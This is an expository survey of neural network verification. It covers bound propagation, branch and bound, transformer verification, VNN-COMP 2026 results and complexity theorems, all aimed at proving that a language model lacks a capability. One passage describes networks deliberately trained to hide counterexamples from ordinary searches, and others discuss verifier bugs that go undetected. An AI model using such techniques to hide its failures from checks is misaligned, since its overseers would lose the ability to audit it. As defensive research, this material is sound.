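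A ReLU needs a switch only if its input can be either positive or negative. If x₁ ran from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, then a and b would always be positive, and y would be 2x₁. Tjeng and colleagues attribute much of their verifier's speed to this effect, because when inputs vary only a little, most ReLUs' inputs never change sign. Wide input sets take longer to verify because more ReLUs need switches, and drawing conclusions about a capability would require a very wide set, such as every prompt of a certain length. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it leaves some questions open.

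### Combining fast limits with case splitting

Most strong verifiers today use branch and bound. They split a problem into cases and compute bounds on the network's output in each one, until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. The best-known of these verifiers, α,β-CROWN, computes the bounds with CROWN.

In the example, CROWN's first limit of 3 is too high, so the verifier splits on the sign of a. If a is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and y is at most 0.5b + 1, which is at most 2, so this case needs no more work. If a is positive, the limit is

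$$a + 0.5b + 1 \;=\; 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3,$$

and the split has gained nothing. The verifier splits this case again, on the sign of b, and gets y = 2x₁ in one half and y = x₁ + x₂ in the other, both at most 2. That completes the proof, with three cases instead of four. In a large network, a lot depends on which ReLU to split, and verifiers use quick estimates of how much each split would improve the limit.

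CROWN by itself does not use the information that a split provides about other values. Suppose that in the case where a is negative, the verifier needs an upper limit on 2x₁ + x₂. Looking only at the input ranges, it gets 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But a would be 2 there, so the case excludes that point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* with multipliers. Since a is negative, subtracting βa for any β ≥ 0 can only increase the expression, so

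$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2).$$

With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, and the limit falls from 3 to 1, which is exact. Every non-negative β gives a correct limit, so the verifier can stop tuning β at any point and still be sound. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming to account for the splits, and Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster on standard image networks.

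According to Ladner and colleagues, the current version of α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values, splits on functions other than ReLU, and uses mixed-integer programming on small networks. Some of the tools they describe search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, typically by repeatedly moving an input in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the specification. This quickly disproves many false specifications.

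Clever limits don't remove the exponential growth. Suppose a larger network adds up the outputs of k copies of the small one, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 2k, and the straight lines give a limit of 3k. To prove that the total is at most 2k + 0.5, a verifier that splits on signs has to lower every copy's limit to 2 in every case. Each copy requires three cases, so the whole network requires 3ᵏ. Twenty copies have only 40 ReLUs but need about 3.5 billion cases.

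A person would notice that the copies don't affect one another and would treat them separately. In a trained network they usually do. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

### What attention adds

The networks considered so far multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies uncertain values by each other. For each position in the text, it computes a query, a vector that represents the kind of information useful there, and a key, a vector that represents the kind of information available there. The relevance of one position to another is the sum of the products of matching entries in the first position's key and the second's query, and both factors in each product change when the prompt changes.

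The same two inputs show how much accuracy this can cost. Let one entry of the query be a and the matching entry of the key be b. Their product is

$$ab = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2,$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Intervals only show that it lies between −4 and 4. Linear methods enclose the product between planes instead. When a and b lie between −2 and 2, two planes fit equally well from above:

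$$ab \le 2a - 2b + 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad ab \le -2a + 2b + 4.$$

Written in terms of the inputs, they are 4 + 4x₂ and 4 − 4x₂, so either one alone allows values up to 8. Their average is 4 for all inputs.

An earlier transformer verifier always used the same one of the two planes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how to choose a better mixture of both. The smaller of two quantities P and Q equals P − ReLU(P − Q), so the verifier can combine the planes with a ReLU and bound it with existing methods. The slope α of the ReLU's lower line sets the mixture, and the verifier can tune α by gradient steps, as in α-CROWN.

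They tested the new method on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They measured the certified radius, which here is how far the embedding of a single word can be moved with the property still proved. The new method made little difference on models with one layer, but on models with six layers it reached radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier's. The gain probably grows with depth because the errors from each layer carry over to the next.

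Even the best mixture of planes gives an upper limit of 4 when the true maximum is 1, because it uses only the separate ranges of a and b. A verifier that treats x₁² and x₂² as variables themselves can get the exact answer just from x₁² being at most 1 and x₂² being at least 0. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) applies this idea to a whole attention head, the unit that computes one set of relevance scores and the weighted average that goes with them. It puts the products of all the uncertain quantities in a matrix and imposes a condition on the whole matrix that keeps them consistent with one another. On every head of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, this gave tighter limits than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Ataei also proves that any method that bounds one operation at a time adds up separate worst cases, as intervals did with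 a and b, although the true error has a single joint worst case.

Softmax turned out to be less of an obstacle than it looks, but a verifier that bounds its numerator and denominator separately can still get very loose bounds. For two scores that each lie between 0 and 1, this method gives a range of about 0.18 to 1.36 for a probability, although the true range is about 0.27 to 0.73. A verifier can find the true range by setting one score to its maximum and the other to its minimum, and then the reverse. To relate the scores to the values that the head reads, Ataei uses the exponential itself as the lower bound and a straight line between the ends of its range as the upper bound. The line's error shrinks with the square of the range's width, so it is very small when the range is narrow.

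Layer normalization involves a division. For one entry of a vector x it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{variance}(x) + c}} + b_i,$$

where gᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers and c is a tiny constant. The denominator depends on the same uncertain entries as the numerator. If the verifier cannot rule out a variance close to zero, its limits on the quotient can become enormous.

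Much of the 2026 work avoids this step. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verify use a simplified normalization that does not compute the variance. The competition's vision transformer benchmark replaces layer normalization with batch normalization, which after training is only a multiplication and an addition with fixed numbers. Ataei varies the vectors after GPT-2 has normalized them. These results help in developing methods, but a proof about an ordinary language model has to include the division in every layer.

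### Which properties verifiers can express

Albarghouthi says robustness is the most-studied property of neural networks, partly because researchers can state it without knowing much about the task. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on also covers several other kinds of property.

| Property | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Small changes to a given input leave the answer the same | An image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
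| Output range | Inputs in stated ranges give outputs in a stated range | A network that plans power generation breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Monotonicity | A larger input never gives a smaller output | An estimate of how many database records match a query grows as the query gets wider |
| Equivalence | Two networks give nearly the same outputs on the same inputs | A network behaves as before after compression or retraining |
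| Safe region for a controller | A measure similar to energy keeps falling, so the system settles down | A network that flies a quadrotor drone brings it back to a steady hover |

Verifier developers write such properties in a shared format, VNN-LIB. A file in this format describes a counterexample, and the verifier has to determine whether one exists. Until recently, the format could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the same network, so researchers had to merge two copies into one larger network. The verifier couldn't reuse the limits it had found for one copy on the other.

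*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version of the format, which the competition first used in 2026. A specification can now refer to several networks, to the same network several times, and to networks with more than one input or output. It can also put conditions on values inside a network, such as the output of an attention layer. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new format, including one on monotonicity for the aircraft networks.

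Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the format an exact mathematical meaning in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which the first version lacked. For fixed networks f, a specification stands for the question whether

$$\exists X : \; A_1(X, f(X)) \wedge \dots \wedge A_k(X, f(X)),$$

where X stands for all the inputs together and each A is a condition built from sums, products, comparisons, "and" and "or". An author must also state which kind of numbers the verifier should assume. Many verifiers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, while computers round, so a proof can fail to hold for the network as it actually runs. The new format allows such proofs only if the author explicitly accepts them.

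### The five claims about absence as specifications

The first of the five definitions of lacking a capability was that the model never produces a certain text. This is false for a model that samples from its full vocabulary. But if the software always picks the most likely token, one can ask whether any prompt of n tokens leads to the text. A counterexample is a prompt after which each token of the text, in turn, has the highest score. A single run of the model over the prompt followed by the text computes all these scores, so the question can be written even in the old format.

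Verifiers add little to the claim about fixed tasks with a fixed prompt, because the input is known exactly and one can run the model on it. The difficulty is summing the probabilities of all the answers that would count as success, and bound propagation over inputs doesn't help with that.

The claim about every prompt of up to n tokens comes closest to what verifiers were built for. The input size is fixed, so each prompt length needs its own specification, but this is a minor nuisance. It is less obvious how to handle answers that nobody knows in advance. One solution, which the new format can express, is to treat the answer's tokens as unknowns too and use a second network to test for success. A counterexample is then a prompt and an answer such that the model, always taking the most likely token, writes the answer and the second network accepts it.

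It can also express the repaired claim about addition, in which the attacker writes the preamble first. The specification would contain 8,100 copies of the model, one for each pair of two-digit numbers, all with the same preamble. If the answer is a single token, a counterexample is a preamble for which the average probability of the right answer exceeds ε. With longer, sampled answers and a less exact success test, the specification would have to list every acceptable answer and would quickly become too long to write down.

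A verifier may be unable to prove a specification even when we can write one. A prompt consists of tokens, so each position holds one of perhaps 100,000 separate embeddings. Bound propagation would replace these points with a range that contains them all, and over that range nearly every value in the network could be positive or negative. The transformer results above concern small changes to one embedding, or to the vectors that a single head reads. A certified radius around one word's embedding covers a replacement word only if the replacement's embedding falls within it.

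These formats cannot express the claim about every tool and harness, because a specification names particular networks and cannot refer to every program that someone might connect to them. A specification could include a particular harness that ran for a fixed number of steps and did only arithmetic, but not a web browser or a Python interpreter.

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights as constants, which is an obstacle to verifying the claim about fine-tuning. Some researchers do let the weights vary. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can handle small changes to them, according to Ladner and colleagues. But a limit on how far the weights can move is a poor substitute for a limit on the attacker's budget. The new format also allows two networks with the same structure and different weights, so a verifier could check whether a particular fine-tuned model still behaves like the original.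 Someone would have to do the fine-tuning first, and the result would apply only to that model.

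## What verifiers can handle today

The best measurement of what verifiers can prove in practice is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 edition, and that the organisers ran them all on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with a graphics chip that has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used one with many processors and no graphics chip.

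Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related questions form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this. In practice a tool gets between 20 seconds and about an hour per question. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a timeout or a result of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A tool can therefore get full marks on a benchmark while leaving many of its questions unsolved.

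The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. The table shows the six best tools and two lower-ranked ones for comparison. The last column also includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Score (at most 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
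| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of the questions. It had also won in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires proofs, which are harder for a simple tool to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs a standard search for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

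Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques with a fast solver for case splitting that may be new. If two people with a coding agent can nearly match a tool that several universities have developed for years, a shortage of programmers is unlikely to hold verification back much longer.

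We can infer little about neural networks in general from the 94% figure, because the people who propose benchmarks choose questions that suit the time limits. Also, almost a third of the questions come from a single benchmark about very small text classifiers.

### Large networks and wide input sets

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 questions, with an average of 20 minutes for each. Some let a single pixel of a photograph change, and others let all 150,528 pixel values change slightly. The competition's largest networks have not grown since at least 2022, when they had up to 140 million parameters (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large.

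The difficulty of verification depends on the number of parameters and on how many inputs vary and how far. These benchmarks from the 2026 competition give an idea of the range.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to 150,528 values | Small changes to one photograph |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges |
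| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Each colour value of one image changes by at most 1/255 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Wide ranges of distance, speed and angle |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state the system can be in, within bounds |

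Verifiers are tested on networks with millions of parameters only when the property covers a small set of inputs or the network takes very few inputs. The properties that cover every possible input are for networks with a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. Verifiers have become much faster on these problems. The collision-avoidance questions originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

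The vision transformers are the models in the main track closest to a language model in architecture, and they are tiny. One has two layers and the other has three, each with three attention heads, and neither uses layer normalization. They sort small images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. The models were kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The benchmark also excludes images that a CROWN-like method could easily handle, so it is harder than a random sample would be.

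The safeNLP benchmark uses two text classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a classifier with 128 hidden units takes as input. To build a specification, the designers altered letters and words in a sentence, had another language model rephrase it, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

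Such a proof covers the classifier but not the language model in front of it. Nothing guarantees that a new rewording will fall inside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger model. This is sensible, but proving something about the filter doesn't establish what the larger model can do.

### When time runs out

Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be easier to verify. For one new benchmark, the designer trained six image classifiers this way, which made them somewhat less accurate. He then used α,β-CROWN to check, for 10,000 images per network, whether small changes to the image could alter the classifier's answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

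The timeout rate averaged 5% but varied widely between networks. On one set of images, the standard network classified 83.5% correctly, and the verifier proved the answer robust for 66.0%. A wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3%, because 14.3% of the properties timed out, compared with 6.6% for the standard network. If all the timed-out properties were true, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, but the best available verifier cannot establish this.

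Developers train language models to predict text and to be useful, without any training of this sort, so the ranges that a verifier computes for the models' values are loose.

### How far to trust a proof

A program can have bugs even if the method it implements is sound. Agate, a new tool that came last, gave 955 wrong answers. Its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The next highest counts were 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. The competition's count does not separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs. A false proof is much more serious than an invalid counterexample, which does little harm because anyone can run the network on it and see that the counterexample is wrong.

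False proofs are also hard to detect. In 2021, when two tools disagreed, the organisers decided by majority vote. Since 2022, the tool that claims a violation has had to produce a counterexample, and if it can't, the organisers treat the other tool's proof as correct. They therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. This method never proves a property, and its developer calls the results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proved properties and recorded only two wrong answers of any kind. Most of the 204 properties are probably true, but SobolBox may have made errors that the competition didn't detect.

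A better way to check a verifier is to test it on networks with known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and robustly correct answers almost everywhere else, so that standard searches would miss the chosen points. Using 206 of these hidden counterexamples, its designers found bugs in three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). The competition has since adopted the idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that year's version of the test was false, so a tool that reported a proof probably had a bug. These networks also matter for capability testing, because they show that someone can deliberately build a network whose failures ordinary searches don't find.

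Verifiers seem to risk errors on transformers too. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes in a footnote an error in Marabou on the vision transformers. Marabou had passed the problem to a commercial optimiser, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed where the researchers expected one.

Rounding causes errors even when the program has no bugs. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the conditions exactly. An output that missed its condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers could not use it to declare another tool's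 proof wrong. They admit this is a compromise, since the reference program that checks the outputs also rounds.

Verifying the actual program instead of an idealised network avoids the problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for networks written in C, testing eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. The largest of these networks have 170,000 parameters.

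In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Branch-and-bound proofs suit this well. The verifier would record the cases and, for each one, the slopes and multipliers that gave the final limit. A short program would confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and redo the arithmetic. How the verifier found the numbers would not matter, because any permitted slope or multiplier gives a valid limit. This would be particularly valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code a machine wrote, because users would have to trust only the checker.

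### Proofs about text transformers

Research on verifying text transformers began with classifiers. In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended bounds like CROWN's to attention, and in 2021 Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. Both methods take inputs of a fixed length and check whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when the embeddings of some words change slightly.

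In much of the 2026 work, researchers still try to answer this question, but for larger movements. Liu and colleagues tested their refinement of Shi's method on ten models, with 140 verification tasks for each. Eight have one to six layers, and the other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. On TinyBERT, the certified radius for a single word was up to about 2.7 times as large as with the older method. They measured these radii, not the share of properties proved. Huang, Wei and colleagues also use adjustable linear limits for the products inside attention, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

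All these models only classify text. Work on models that generate text, such as GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), has so far covered only parts of them. Ataei computed limits for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the model's first two layers and tests whether an observation about an attention head on one input remains true for nearby inputs. In the second layer, with a perturbation of size 0.001, its method proved this in 47.9% of 480 cases, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

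For the first layer, with a perturbation of 0.005, the same method certified 85.4% of cases, plain intervals 8.5% and CROWN 0.2%. Yet a search found counterexamples in all but 44.8% of cases. A sound method cannot certify a property that a search has refuted, so 85.4% and 44.8% can both be right only if they refer to different properties. It is also surprising that intervals beat CROWN, which does better on small models. The explanation given is that intervals can bound the whole product of query and key at once, whereas CROWN loses accuracy at each step.

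GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so even the better results stop well short of the model's output. Some researchers explicitly aim to verify models of this type from end to end. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, is subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a way of describing sets of values, for example as intervals or zonotopes.

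A different line of work removes the limit on length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study Mamba and similar designs, which read text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size. Since the same update applies at every step, a verifier can look for a range that the summary never leaves. If it finds one, the result holds for text of any length. In their experiments, a document follows a passage that repeats any number of times, and an adversary may alter each copy differently. For some small models trained for this purpose, the share of documents certified was within a few percentage points of the share certified without the repeated passage.

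These results have strict limits. The certificates cover repeating passages. Another version covers every possible context made from a given set of tokens, but in the tests it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. Training Mamba itself in this way reduced its accuracy to below 78% in two of three runs. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic.

### Two gaps

To get from these results to a proof about a frontier language model, verifiers would have to handle both a larger network and an input set that is larger and of a different kind.

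Memory accounts for part of the first gap. Methods like CROWN express each value in a layer as a formula in the inputs, so the number of coefficients is the number of values times the number of inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 4,000 numbers in each embedding, has 4 million inputs. If a layer also has 4 million values, its formulas need 16 trillion coefficients. At four bytes each, these take up 64 terabytes, while the graphics chip in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory.

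Engineering can probably reduce this problem. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations have to fit all the matrices on one chip. They adapt techniques for training large models to split the work across several chips. Depth is harder to deal with, because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) observes that the best verifiers usually use sound but incomplete methods for large networks. Better bounds and more hardware both help, though, and nothing in the competition results suggests that progress on size has to stop at VGG16.

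Suppose verifiers keep improving until one handles a trillion-parameter model as well as today's tools handle image classifiers. It could then prove that the model's next token stays the same when the embeddings in a particular prompt change slightly. That is useful, but the proof covers only that prompt and its surroundings, whereas a claim that the model lacks a capability must also hold for prompts that have nothing in common with any example the developer has thought of.

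Verifying larger sets of texts around each prompt does not solve this. Xie and Alanwar also consider sets in which every word may change to any of up to eight near-synonyms, which gives about 10⁹⁵ texts for a hundred words. Even if a single proof could cover such a set, covering all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of a hundred tokens would take more than 10⁴⁰⁴ proofs.

The alternative is to put all prompts into one set and split it into cases as needed. Today's verifiers can do this for the controllers in the table, which have at most six inputs. With more inputs, it becomes difficult even for very small networks. Another benchmark in the competition turns logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks with a single hidden layer, and lets every input range from 0 to 1. Proving the property then means solving the puzzle, which can be very hard even though the network is small. The safeNLP classifier has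 only 4,000 parameters, but its proofs cover only boxes around sentences that researchers had collected. Shrinking a language model to that size would therefore close the gap in network size but not the gap in which inputs a proof covers.

The kind of input set matters as well as its size. Verifiers work with continuous ranges, but prompts are separate points, and in one special case working with the points directly is easier. Ataei proves that the worst case for a single attention head is hard to compute when its input vectors vary over continuous boxes, but that an efficient exact method exists when each position holds one of a list of tokens. In principle, the list could be the entire vocabulary, so one could find the worst case for a first-layer head over every prompt of a given length. From the second layer on, each vector depends on all the tokens before it, so the list of values it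 can take may be as long as the list of prompts.

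## Theorems on the limits of verification

Verifiers can find the worst case for a first-layer attention head over every prompt of a given length, but with a second layer they may have to check as many cases as there are prompts. This could be a weakness of current methods or a property of the problem itself. Complexity theory studies how much work a problem takes by any method, and computability theory studies which questions no program can answer. Both fields have produced theorems about neural networks. None of these theorems shows that verifying a language model is impossible, though people sometimes quote them as proof that it is.

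### From a logic formula to a network

The basic theorem is that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one given condition and produces an output that meets another. If the output condition describes a violation, verifying the network means showing that no such input exists. Katz and colleagues argued for the theorem in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

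A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

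The usual way to show that a problem is this hard is to translate 3SAT into it. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true, for example

$$(A \vee B \vee C) \wedge (\neg A \vee B \vee D) \wedge (\neg B \vee \neg C \vee \neg D),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Sälzer and Lange's method turns this formula into a network with four inputs (a for A, b for B and so on), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and the first bracket becomes

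$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the three brackets, so its output is 3 exactly when the formula is true. The inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 achieve this.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which could ruin the translation. If every input is 0.5, every bracket equals 1 and the output is 3, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange therefore compute a second quantity for each input,

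$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and require it to be zero, which happens only at 0 and 1. The corresponding part of the 2017 proof let through every number from 0 to 1.

A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus also solve 3SAT quickly. Verifying simple networks is no easier in general. A variant of the construction has a single hidden layer, with 2n + m ReLUs for a formula with n variables and m brackets. The problem also stays NP-complete when the weights can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

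The other half of the proof shows that a "yes" is easy to check. Someone who knows which ReLUs are switched on can treat the network as linear and use standard methods to find the input quickly. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the number of ReLUs, since one can try every combination when there are only a few. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks for which a fast method exists.

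### Evidence of a leak and evidence of its absence

Feng and Stiller (2026) prove similar theorems about language models in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They fix a maximum prompt length, a rule for choosing tokens and a judge, which is a program that decides whether an output reveals something forbidden. The judge serves as the success test, so asking whether any prompt causes a leak is almost the same as asking whether any prompt brings out a capability.

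If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete. Certifying that none does is co-NP-complete, or as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. A leak can be demonstrated with a short prompt that anyone can run. But Feng and Stiller prove that no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which few researchers expect. This limits what the competition's organisers can expect from verifiers that produce checkable proofs. A separate program could still check each step, but for some models the proof would be far too long to write down.

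Sampling makes the exact problem even harder. Confirming that a single prompt succeeds with probability at most ε may require summing over an enormous number of possible random outcomes, and one must confirm this bound for every prompt. The check is easier if all the randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model has already computed, because one can read the probability of success from the table. It is also easier if every model considered either stays clearly below ε on all prompts or clearly exceeds it on some prompt, because repeated sampling is then enough to check a suspicious prompt.

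Feng and Stiller also examine which designs are easy to certify. An efficient exact method exists for models in which every layer but the last attends only to a few neighbouring tokens, and a single head in the last layer attends to the whole text and chooses between two output tokens. With two layers that attend to the whole text, even with one head each, certification is co-NP-complete. Ordinary language models have dozens of such layers, so the explosion in computation after the first layer is a property of the general problem, and better software will not remove it in every case.

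### Transformers that read texts of any length

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) drop the limit on text length. They study encoders, transformers that read a whole text at once, which here output only "accept" or "reject". They ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. The claim that it accepts none is about the simplest claim of absence, so more complicated claims are generally at least as hard to prove.

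For an idealised class of encoders, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly for every encoder in the class. The proof uses a puzzle with a few types of tile, rules about which types may lie next to or below each other, and a prescribed first and last tile. The task is to fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No program can determine for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because successive rows can record the steps of any computation.

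One can write a finished triangle of tiles as a text, row by row. Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer encoder that accepts a text only if it describes a correct tiling. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text. In the third layer, one attention head looks up the next tile and another looks up the tile below. For a tile in a row of five, the tile below is five positions later in the text. The last layer combines the results. A program that could decide whether any given encoder of this kind accepts at least one text could also solve the tile puzzle, which no program can do.

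This theorem requires texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with the text. It also assumes hardmax, a form of attention that ignores every position except those with the highest score, whereas real models use softmax. The precision assumption matters most in practice, because real models store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues prove that with fixed precision, it is decidable whether the encoder accepts any text. Because each number can take only finitely many values, a very long text must contain stretches that can be cut without changing the result. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one below a certain length, and a program can try every text below that length.

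That length can be exponential in the size of the encoder. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use arbitrary positional encodings. This is worse than NP-completeness because mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which remains unproven for NP-complete problems.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, reach an even higher level of difficulty for transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position. They show that a small transformer of this kind can count up to

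$$2^{2^N},$$

where N grows with the size of the transformer, and that the shortest text it accepts may be about that long. For N = 10, the number is roughly 2 × 10³⁰⁸. Testing shorter texts would reveal nothing, because the transformer would reject them all.

Texts like that are too long for any context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account. Limiting the length makes the problem much less extreme.

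| Length of the text | Precision of the numbers | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Grows with the text | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| At most n tokens | Either | Decidable, NP-complete when the work is measured against n |

Only the last row applies to a deployed model, and it matches Feng and Stiller's result for bounded prompts. Changing the architecture doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) contains a similar undecidability theorem for the family of designs that includes Mamba.

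None of these theorems excludes incomplete methods such as bound propagation, as Sälzer and colleagues point out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to behavioral properties of programs, such as never outputting the letter X, but not to properties of their code, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

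Suppose a verifier could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, acts unsafely if the result is "safe", and acts safely if the result is "unsafe". The result is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show that no method can decide for every AI system whether its outputs are always acceptable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and argues that an AI system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe.

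The theorem shows that no single method works for all programs. It does not show whether a particular language model can be verified, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against reading it as a statement about a particular program. Some individual programs can still be verified. For example, two short cases were enough to establish what Java's abs function does.

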